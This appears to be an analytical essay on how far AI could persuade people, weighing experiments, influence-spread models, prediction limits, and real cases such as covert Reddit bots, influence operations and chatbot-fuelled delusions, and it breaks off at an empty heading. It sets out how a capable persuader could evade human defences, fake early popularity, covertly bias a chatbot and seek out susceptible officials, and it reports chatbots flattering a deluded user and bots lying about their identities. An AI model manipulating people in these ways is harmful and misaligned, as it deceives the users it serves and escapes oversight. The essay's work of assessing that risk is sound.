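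Early experimenters reported that hypnotised people would pick up a venomous snake or throw acid at someone. In 1965 Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated these experiments and added a comparison group who only pretended to be hypnotised. Five of the six hypnotised participants tried to pick up the snake, took a coin out of a dish of acid, and threw what they thought was acid at an assistant. All six pretenders did the same. Nobody was harmed, and participants later explained that they had been sure the experimenters would not let anyone come to harm.

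The experiment therefore gives no evidence that hypnosis can override a person's values, but it doesn't rule this out, because researchers can't ethically ask for a really harmful act and participants know this. The experiment does show that ordinary trust in an institution can produce behaviour that looks like mind control, so a persuader who could make a dangerous act seem safe and official wouldn't need hypnosis.

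### Which defences a better persuader could get around

A more capable persuader could avoid several of these defences without discovering anything new about the mind. It could phrase orders as suggestions, hide that it was trying to persuade, and use arguments that nobody had inoculated Anna against. It could remind her of whichever of her beliefs supported its message. It could have thousands of accounts repeat a claim so that the claim felt familiar and widely shared.

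Other defences follow from good reasoning, and a persuader can't get past them by cleverness alone. If Anna discounts claims she can't check from a source with a stake in her decision, the persuader has to offer evidence that she can check, or mislead her about who it is and what it wants. A fixed rule, such as never sending money without first ringing the bank, protects her even when she has been fooled, as long as she keeps to it.

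Earning trust over time is harder to classify, because it is reasonable to trust a source that has been right before. Suppose Anna gets investment tips from a stranger. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is honest, a 40% chance that he is a careless fraud whose tips are bad half the time, and a 10% chance that he is a patient fraud who will give only good tips until she trusts him with her savings. After ten good tips, she has nearly ruled out the careless fraud, and her confidence that he is honest has risen to 83%. It would still be 83% after a thousand more, because a patient fraud gives the same tips as an honest man.

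Patience limits how many people a human fraudster can deceive, because he can cultivate only a few victims at a time, but it would limit a machine very little. If Anna gave the patient fraud a 40% chance and the careless one 10%, her confidence should never rise above 56%, however many good tips she received. Few people are likely to make that adjustment unprompted, since hardly anyone they know would be honest for years in order to deceive them once.

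## Models and experiments on influencing whole populations

A persuader that wants to change a law or start a movement needs far more people than it can talk to, so it depends on its converts to persuade others. Dughmi and Xu proved that finding the best public message for many voters is hard even to approximate. Choosing whom to talk to first is much easier, at least for a persuader that knows how ideas spread.

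### Choosing whom to convince first

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) considers a persuader that can convince *k* people directly and wants the idea to reach as many others as possible. In one of the paper's models, the independent cascade, each newly convinced person gets one chance to convince each unconvinced contact, and succeeds with a fixed probability. This repeats until a round brings no new converts.

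Finding the best *k* people to persuade is NP-hard because set cover is a special case. In that case, every attempt succeeds, contacts don't pass the idea on, and the persuader has to find *k* people whose contacts together include everybody.

However, a simple greedy method comes reasonably close to the best possible result. It first picks the person who would bring in the most converts on average, then repeatedly picks whoever would add the most to the total. This works because each person adds fewer converts when more people have already been picked, since some of that person's contacts would already be converted. Suppose the best *k* people would bring in 100 converts and the persuader has 40 so far. Adding all *k* would gain at least the missing 60, so at least one of them would add 60/*k* or more. Each greedy pick therefore closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* picks,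 at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy method therefore gets at least 63% of the best possible result.

Suppose the reservoir's opponents have time to convince two of three people in Anna's village. The publican talks to villagers 1, 2, 4 and 5, the vicar to 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher to 4, 5 and 6. The villagers don't pass the idea on. If each conversation succeeds 80% of the time, convincing the publican produces 4.2 converts on average, and convincing the vicar or the teacher produces 3.4, including the person convinced. The greedy method picks the publican first and then the vicar, for an average of 6.32 converts. Choosing the vicar and the teacher, who share no listeners, would produce 6.8, so the greedy method gets 93% of the best result.

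| Chance that a conversation succeeds | Publican and vicar | Vicar and teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.32 converts | 3.20 converts |
| 50% | 5.00 converts | 5.00 converts |
| 80% | 6.32 converts | 6.80 converts |

Which pair is better depends on the chance of success. Opponents who assumed 80% when the truth was 20% would choose the wrong pair, but they would win only about a tenth of a convert fewer than with the right one. They would overestimate their total by much more, expecting 6.8 converts and getting 3.2.

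Forecasts can be even less reliable in large networks. Kempe and his colleagues ran their model on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authored papers. When they set the chance of success at 1% per shared paper, each person they targeted convinced only about three others. When they set it at 10%, one well-chosen person convinced almost a quarter of the network. They chose both figures for illustration and didn't try to measure the real chance.

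A little arithmetic explains why reach is so sensitive. If each convert convinces *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, a single initial convert leads to

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

converts in total. This is 5 if *R* is 0.8 and 10 if *R* is 0.9, so underestimating *R* by about a tenth halves the forecast. If *R* is above 1, the idea may spread until it runs out of people to convince.

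Computation is a much smaller obstacle. *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012) gives a method that comes arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee in time roughly proportional to the size of the network. No fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. The paper also notes that data on social networks and influence go out of date quickly, so a persuader would have to keep recalculating.

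The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which some kinds of behaviour don't have. A worker might join a strike only once half of her colleagues have joined, so the first few strikers have no effect on her, but the one who brings the total to half does. Kempe and colleagues point out that with fixed thresholds like this, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (2017) proves a similar result for networks made up of communities within communities. People are probably more likely to wait for others in this way when an action is risky or requires sacrifice, so models with diminishing returns may describe the spread of gossip better than the spread of revolutions.

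### Parallel audiences and different hits

In the independent cascade model, a person's chance of convincing a friend doesn't depend on how popular the idea already is. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested what happens when people can see what others have chosen. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

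Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a random arrangement. In the second, they appeared in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

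In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among participants who chose independently. The hits also differed between worlds, especially in the second experiment. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

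Knowing more about the songs or the participants wouldn't have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and similar participants. A simple model shows how such uncertainty can arise. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener chooses a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. At the start, a song's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. But if 70 of the first 100 listeners choose the same song, its final share will probably be within nine points of 70%.

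A persuader could exploit this by faking early downloads. Ten fake downloads at the start would give a song an average final share of 92%. If the persuader waited until 100 listeners had divided evenly, ten fake downloads would raise its average final share only to 54%.

Real listeners also care about quality, which makes them harder to steer. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people the songs' true popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that songs with high appeal eventually recovered. It also cites a reanalysis of the original experiment, which found that popularity moved closer to the independent ratings as downloads accumulated.

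Political opinions can depend on early choices too. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Michael Macy and others in which partisan groups switched sides on policy issues between trials. Someone who influenced the first few people might therefore decide which party adopted a new cause. This is less likely to work on an issue like abortion, where nearly everyone already knows their party's position.

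A persuader might rehearse a campaign on a simulated society. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models, each simulating thousands of listeners who read lyrics and recommended songs. Most of these populations followed the crowd much more than people had. When the agents saw popularity counts beside songs in random order, their recommendations diverged from independent choices about nine times as far as the human participants' downloads had, on a standard statistical measure. When the songs were ranked by popularity, the divergence was about four times the human figure. The comparison is rough, because the humans heard real music and downloaded it. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the songs were ranked. A persuader that rehearsed on a weaker model would probably overestimate how easily a few early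 supporters could start a movement.

### How well anyone can predict social outcomes

To plan a long campaign in advance, a persuader would have to predict both what will spread and how people's lives will change. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts to try to predict how many times users would share a link. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation that a model explains, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

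Their best model reached 0.48, and only on posts for which they had complete information. The user's past success alone gave almost the same accuracy. Information about the content, such as its topic and how often users had shared the same link before, gave less than 0.05. This suggests a persuader would gain more from a popular account than from a better post. But the researchers' measures of content were crude, and a model that understood the posts might have done better.

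In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) used Google's Gemini to label the images and text of 46,578 memes, about 5% of which went viral. On a measure where guessing scores about 0.05 and perfect prediction scores 1, models that used only the content scored about 0.13. A model that also used the author, the community and the first 30 minutes of activity scored 0.43. With seven hours of activity it scored 0.80, but some memes had already become popular by then.

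Life outcomes have been even harder to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best R² was about 0.2 for two outcomes and 0.05 for the other four, only slightly better than a four-variable model. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

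Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, extended this to 484 outcomes from the same survey. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and the median R² was 0.03. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). They used established types of models, so the result doesn't show what the newest AI could do.

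Evidence is mixed on whether language models make better predictions about people than older methods do. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people beat traditional models across 18 prediction tasks. But Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in a 2024 contest to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years (*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). A language model trained on official records from the whole population scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed births and wrongly predicted births. An older kind of model, based on decision trees, scored 0.59.

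The best model trained on survey answers scored 0.76, although it learned from fewer than 1,000 people, compared with about four million for the official records. The two scores aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey group, but the survey model also did better when the researchers tested both models on the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and that question alone gave a score of 0.64. This is another case in which asking people works better than collecting other data about them.

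### Missing data and chance

A prediction may be poor because of missing information, a bad model or chance. More data and better models could reduce the first two kinds of error, but not error due to chance. To separate these causes, researchers can simulate a world in which they know everything relevant except how the chance events will turn out. The best accuracy possible in this simulation is an estimate of the limit on accuracy in the real world.

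| Task | Best real accuracy | Simulated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| How often users share a link (R²) | 0.48 | 0.93 if all links are equally contagious, 0.60 if contagiousness varies by 15% |
| Births, from survey answers (F1) | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Births, from official records (F1) | 0.59 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

For births, better data or methods might close much of the gap. Sivak and colleagues included chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, but not in whether people lose a job or meet a partner, so the true ceiling is probably lower. For shared links, Martin and colleagues think the practical ceiling is close to what they achieved. The ceiling falls when some links are more contagious than others, even if the forecaster knows exactly how contagious each is, because the most contagious links vary most in how far they spread.

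These ceilings depend on what the researchers counted as chance. Whether a particular follower looks at her phone at noon is random in the simulation, but someone watching her might predict it. A low score on one dataset is also weak evidence about what is possible in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about the Fragile Families Challenge, and argues that larger datasets and more informative variables might make some life outcomes more predictable.

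Someone steering a whole population also doesn't need to predict individuals. If each of a million people independently has a 15% chance of having a child, the share who do will almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of 15%, even if nobody can predict which people will. This randomness averages out only when people act independently. In Music Lab, when participants could see one another's choices, small chance differences early on grew, so a larger audience didn't guarantee a more predictable result.

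### Rivals

A persuader with opponents also has to predict what they will say. In a 2004 experiment, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question opened with the importance of free speech, and 45% said yes when it opened with the risk of violence. People who heard both arguments mostly took the side that fitted their existing values.

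In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman studied competing arguments about an extremist rally and about limits on urban growth. They found that competition changed the influence of these arguments but didn't eliminate it, and that an argument's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a weak argument could backfire when people also heard a strong one. In a 2010 follow-up, they presented the opposing messages at different times, and many people gave more weight to the latest one, so speaking last may help a persuader as much as having a better argument.

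It is less clear what would happen if one side had a far stronger persuader. Suppose one side wants average support for a policy to be 70 out of 100 and the other wants 30, and each week both sides move opinion by some fraction of its distance from their goal. If the first side's fraction is *a* and the second's is *b*, opinion settles around

(70*a* + 30*b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the two sides are equally strong, the balance settles at 50. In the contest with elite debaters, the AI models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters. The same ratio here would move the balance only to about 55. A side ten times as strong as its rival would get 66.

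Better arguments alone are unlikely to give one side a tenfold advantage, but reaching ten times as many people could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. A company that secretly biased its chatbot would already have an audience, while its opponents would have to find one. The formula assumes that the weaker side only keeps arguing, but that side could also expose the bias, sue the company or persuade people to switch to another chatbot.

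### Correcting course instead of predicting

The limits on prediction matter most to a persuader that must plan everything in advance. A persuader that can observe results and adjust has an easier task, just as a driver can stay in lane without predicting every gust of wind. Martin and colleagues accept that early results can help marketers adjust a running campaign, although they don't count this as predicting success in advance.

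Suppose that average support for a policy drifts at random by about one point a week. After a year without intervention, it will typically be about seven points from where it started. If a persuader can undo half of the deviation each week, support will typically stay within about 1.2 points of the target. If the persuader relies on a weekly poll of 1,000 people, sampling error raises this to about 1.5 points. The persuader must be able to move the whole population by about half a point in a typical week, but it doesn't need to forecast next month's events.

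A persuader can also try many messages at once instead of predicting which will spread. If 5% of memes go viral, each independently of the others, a persuader that posts 100 has a better than 99% chance that at least one will, and it can then promote the ones that do. This selects for memes that people share, which may not be the ones that change minds.

Waiting for evidence can also make an intervention less effective. In the model of the two songs, ten fake downloads had a large effect at the start, when nobody could predict the winner, but a small effect after 100 listeners had made the outcome clearer. Every visible attempt gives opponents a chance to notice the campaign and respond. Some goals allow only one attempt. A campaign can adjust its message every day before a referendum, but if it loses, it may have to wait years for another vote.

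## What has been observed of AI persuasion outside the laboratory

If AI models out-persuade champion debaters, the campaigns, advertisers and intelligence agencies that use them should be getting visibly better results. In November 2026, Tadepalli looked for such results in elections and on social media and found none. A month earlier, Linch (2026) had reached a similar but milder conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought. Linch counts building relationships, holding attention and founding movements as persuasion, and rates current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to the impression that little in the world has changed.

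In a follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) points out that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the usual rate for office work, while software engineers have adopted it much faster. If AI could already do a salesperson's job better than a person can, sales firms should be adopting it at a rate closer to that of software firms. But much of a salesperson's job is getting people to listen, which the experiments don't test because their participants are already listening.

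### Getting people to listen

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both attention and persuasion. In a survey experiment with 5,198 Americans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states offer their residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than ordinary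 campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has since reported that newer models beat campaign ads.

Chen and colleagues then ran an ad on Meta's social networks that offered people $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The ad reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese essay about a *Science* news feature, presents this as only 73 of 8,000 people being willing to talk politics with an AI. That overstates people's reluctance, because the 8,000 were only shown an ad, which some of them probably never noticed.

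It is still a fair measure of what an ad can achieve. The average shift among everyone a persuader targets is the effect on the people it reaches, multiplied by the share it reaches. The table starts from a 10-point effect, close to the average in the large British experiments. The last column assumes that a third of the effect remains after a month, as in the American election experiment.

| Setting | Share reached | Average shift | Average shift a month later |
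|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey | 100% | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| One campaign's chatbot texts, 2026 midterms | 1.7% | 0.17 points | 0.06 points |
| The $1 ad, counting people who wrote twice | 0.9% | 0.09 points | 0.03 points |

Even these figures are high estimates. A 10-point effect is typical of policy questions, but the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points, which would come to 0.07 points at the texts' reply rate. The table also counts every reply as a full conversation, but Tadepalli reports that only 10 to 20% of the voters who answered the texts stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three people in every thousand the campaign targeted. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that the survey participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, which may have made it seem neutral.

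A shift of a tenth of a percentage point would be too small for any poll to detect, but it can matter in a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of nearly six million, or 0.009%.

The attention constraint is weakest for a company whose chatbot people already use. Suppose 20% of the public consulted one chatbot about politics, and it moved each of them by 10 points. The average shift would then be 2 points, more than ten times what the campaign texts could produce. But the company would have to argue openly to get that effect, and people would notice. If it argued covertly and got only a tenth of the effect, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, the average shift would be only 0.2 points.

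### What a persuaded voter costs

Simon also describes AI persuasion as "dirt cheap", at least in theory, and cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot can persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The comparison assumes that chatbots would keep their whole effect in the real world, but that ads would keep only 1% of the effect they have in a survey. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect would survive, and chose the lowest answer to be cautious. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%.

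Showing someone an ad costs about 5 cents. If its lasting effect is 1% of 5 points, the cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.05) = $100.

With the median answer of 14%, it is about $7, and the ads are far cheaper than the chatbots. The ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured.

Ads can also reach far more people than Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Prolific was the cheapest source of conversations, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. If Chen and colleagues had shown their $1 ad to 130 million Americans, they would have expected about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, for around $4 million at the prices they paid. A "vote" here means that someone came to agree with a policy on college fees, which is different from choosing a candidate.

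### How little human campaigns achieve

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which American campaigns had contacted some voters and not others. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters, and when a campaign contacted voters long before election day and measured the effect immediately, though that effect faded before the vote.

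Later studies found effects slightly above zero in some conditions. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political ads during the 2016 presidential campaign and found that the ads changed how much people liked a candidate by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In the 2020 presidential race, Broockman and Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden moved voters more than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew more about. Another team spent $8.9 million on eight months of online ads against Trump in a field experiment with 2 million voters. The ads didn't change average turnout, but they raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and may have lowered it slightly among Trump leaners.

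People's views on issues are easier to change than their choice of candidate. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that ten-minute conversations on doorsteps in Miami had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

This baseline explains much of the gap that puzzles Tadepalli. In the contests on policy questions, AI moved people about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. If human campaigns change almost nobody's vote in a general election, a persuader one and a half times as good will also change almost none. AI should do best where voters know little, as in local races and ballot measures, but Tadepalli presents little evidence about those.

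### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli notes that campaigns admitted the ads weren't very effective. If the ads had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

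Nobody measured the ads' effect on opinion, and an election result is a poor substitute. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and they would already include anyone the ads persuaded early. At an estimated cost of $100 per persuaded voter, the Republican share of the spending would have bought 1.7 million votes, about 1.5% of the turnout in a typical recent midterm, which a polling error could easily hide. At the $7 estimate, it would have bought 24 million votes, which plainly didn't happen. Either the expert estimates are much too high for real elections, or agreeing with a policy in a survey has little to do with votes.

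The ads are also a weak test of AI persuasion in particular. An AI-generated ad probably replaced one that people would have made, so the AI contributed only the difference between them. An ad also can't answer questions. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, because they saw no prospect of changing its mind, and so they talked themselves out of fewer of its points. The AI lost this advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

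Texting chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes their use by a growing number of campaigns, including the campaign of a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting business expect AI to transform it, while others think political texts will stay annoying whoever writes them. The available figures cover only replies and time spent, so they don't show whether the chatbots changed anyone's mind.

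### Influence operations

Tadepalli calls foreign influence operations that use ChatGPT "hilariously" ineffective. The evidence is OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, in which none of five operations rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a message spreads. A message rates 1 if it stays within one group on one platform, 5 if prominent people pass it on, and 6 if it leads to a policy change or other concrete action.

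That evidence is now old. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and had not disrupted one at that level before.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of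 which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which got few likes, views or replies.

The AI contributed little to the 5. Local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI usually didn't see them creating campaign material with it. People who report their own success to a superior also have reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

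As with the midterm ads, the published accounts contain no measurement of opinion. An official denial shows that a claim spread and that someone took it seriously, but not that the public believed it.

### The experiment on Reddit

Only one of these documented uses included a measure of whether people changed their minds. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

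Eagleman reports in *When the bots came to debate* that the AI's comments earned a delta 17% of the time, and 18% when it also had a rough profile of the poster's age, location and politics. The researchers' draft put the rate for ordinary users at about 3%. Linch writes that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated written arguments.

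Some of this success came from lying. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch argues that this makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too.

The result is hard to rely on. *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025) reports that after the researchers revealed what they had done, Reddit threatened legal action and the university said it would not publish the findings. The comparison with ordinary users was also unfair, since many of them may have put little effort into their comments. Posters lose nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether they still held their new opinion a month later.

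Still, the experiment fits the idea that attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion outside the laboratory. The AI did well on a forum where people had already agreed to read arguments against their own views.

### How much could go unnoticed

The Reddit bots ran for four months without anyone on the forum exposing them. This supports the most obvious objection to Tadepalli, that successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has changed their mind because of a no-name account on Twitter, but people who had wouldn't know the account was a bot. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its own models. A careful operator would run an open model on private computers and never appear in a company's report, so clumsy operations are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

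Pretending to be human may make a bot less persuasive, since Tomaino found that people argue less with an AI. However, Chen and colleagues told some participants that their chatbot was a human and others that it was an AI, and found no difference in how much the two groups changed their views.

The objection holds only for small effects. Polls, sales figures and donation records would reveal a large effect even if its cause was hidden. People would notice if support for a policy rose by 20 points in a month, or if a minor party unexpectedly won an election. The lack of any such unexplained swing is good evidence that no one has yet used AI to change a whole country's opinion by a large amount, but it is very weak evidence against shifts of a point or less, or against influence on a few hundred people.

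### Attachments and delusions

Tadepalli covers only politics and social media. The strongest evidence that chatbots can change people's lives comes from private conversations that lasted weeks, in which usually nobody was trying to persuade anyone.

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to warn security agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and its replies kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after he described it to Google's Gemini chatbot, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

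Other users have become attached to a chatbot itself. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. In the most serious cases, families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot for months.

These effects are much larger than a shift of a few points on a policy question, and some of the people affected acted on their new beliefs in ways that did them serious harm. They are also a reason not to extrapolate from 14-minute conversations. No experiment has involved close to 300 hours of conversation, and deliberately trying to produce a delusion would be unethical.

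But it is hard to tell how many of these people would have been unwell anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. According to the World Health Organization, about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be 2.7 million people in a group that size, so the figure of 560,000 doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Experiments haven't settled the matter either. In a four-week trial with 981 people, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end, but lonely people may talk to it more.

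Users also supplied the ideas themselves, and the chatbots mostly agreed with and elaborated on them. Encouraging someone's existing plan is much easier than persuading them to adopt one they would otherwise reject. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that encouraged him, but he had been working towards the attack before he opened his account.

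### The susceptible few and the chosen person

A rare effect on a very large audience still produces many cases. Suppose long use of an AI service leads one person in 10,000 to do something drastic that they wouldn't otherwise have done. A service with 800 million users would then affect 80,000 people, giving newspapers many examples to report. Yet someone who wanted to influence one particular user this way would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding.

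A system that was trying to influence people would presumably do better. If it were 100 times as effective, it would have a 1% chance of influencing a chosen person. That is of little use if it needs the cooperation of one specific official. But if any one of 50 officials would be enough, its chance of success would be about 40%, assuming that the attempts were independent and all 50 talked to it at length.

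The system wouldn't have to identify susceptible people in advance, because it could detect who kept writing for hours and who took its suggestions. Searching for susceptible people this way is much easier than searching for the one message that would persuade a particular person. It suits a fraudster or a cult, because neither needs to persuade anyone in particular.

The clearest cases of AI being used to influence someone in a particular job involve impersonation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which all the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. Paying money on a manager's instructions was part of the employee's job, so the fraudsters only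 had to make the instructions look genuine and didn't need an unusually good argument. A call to the real officer on a known number would have stopped them.

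## Historical cases and thought experiments about a persuader beyond any human

The most influential persuaders on record founded religions, led revolutions or ran cults. People who expect AI to become much more persuasive than any human often cite them, because they did far more than shift opinions by a few points. How well their careers support that expectation depends on how much of their success came from skill and whether more skill would have taken them further.

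### Could anyone found a better cult?

The blogger nostalgebraist can imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubts that an AI could found a "super-cult" that attracted even people who would normally never join a cult, because the best cult leaders may already be about as good as anyone can get.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replies that the burden of proof is on anyone who treats the most extreme case seen so far as the limit. Socrates might have thought that nothing could be colder than about 40°F, because Athens seldom got colder than that. Physicists later used careful experiments, and a theory that explained them, to put the real limit at about −460°F. Nobody has a comparable theory for the limit of persuasion.

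Alexander also says Hubbard is not the most extreme case, because people stop calling a movement a cult when its leader is much more successful. Hitler joined a party of 55 members in 1919 and ruled Germany by 1933. Alexander ranks Mohammed higher still, as a genius at creating movements rather than a manipulator. Mohammed began by converting his family and friends, had to leave his city, and ruled Arabia when he died at 62. Within twenty years, his followers controlled most of the Middle East.

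Alexander is right that the record of human persuaders doesn't set a limit on persuasion, but it is also poor evidence that far greater persuasion is possible. These careers also don't show anyone winning over the people nostalgebraist has in mind, who are strongly disinclined to join. Hitler's party never got more than 37.3% of the vote in a free national election. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church (the "Moonies") around London in 1979. Although all of them had been interested enough to attend, about nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did soon left.

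The size of a movement is also a poor measure of its founder's persuasiveness. Mohammed's followers conquered Egypt and Persia, and most people there converted only over the following centuries. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI could take power through persuasion, but accepts that religions grow mainly through births, conquest and official adoption, because adults already hold rival beliefs. Early Christianity had no army but grew over centuries. The sociologist Rodney Stark calculated that if there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and their number grew by 40% a decade, there would have been about 34 million by 350, more than half the Roman Empire. At that rate, every hundred Christians would need to gain only three or four more a year, including their own children.

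### Skill or luck

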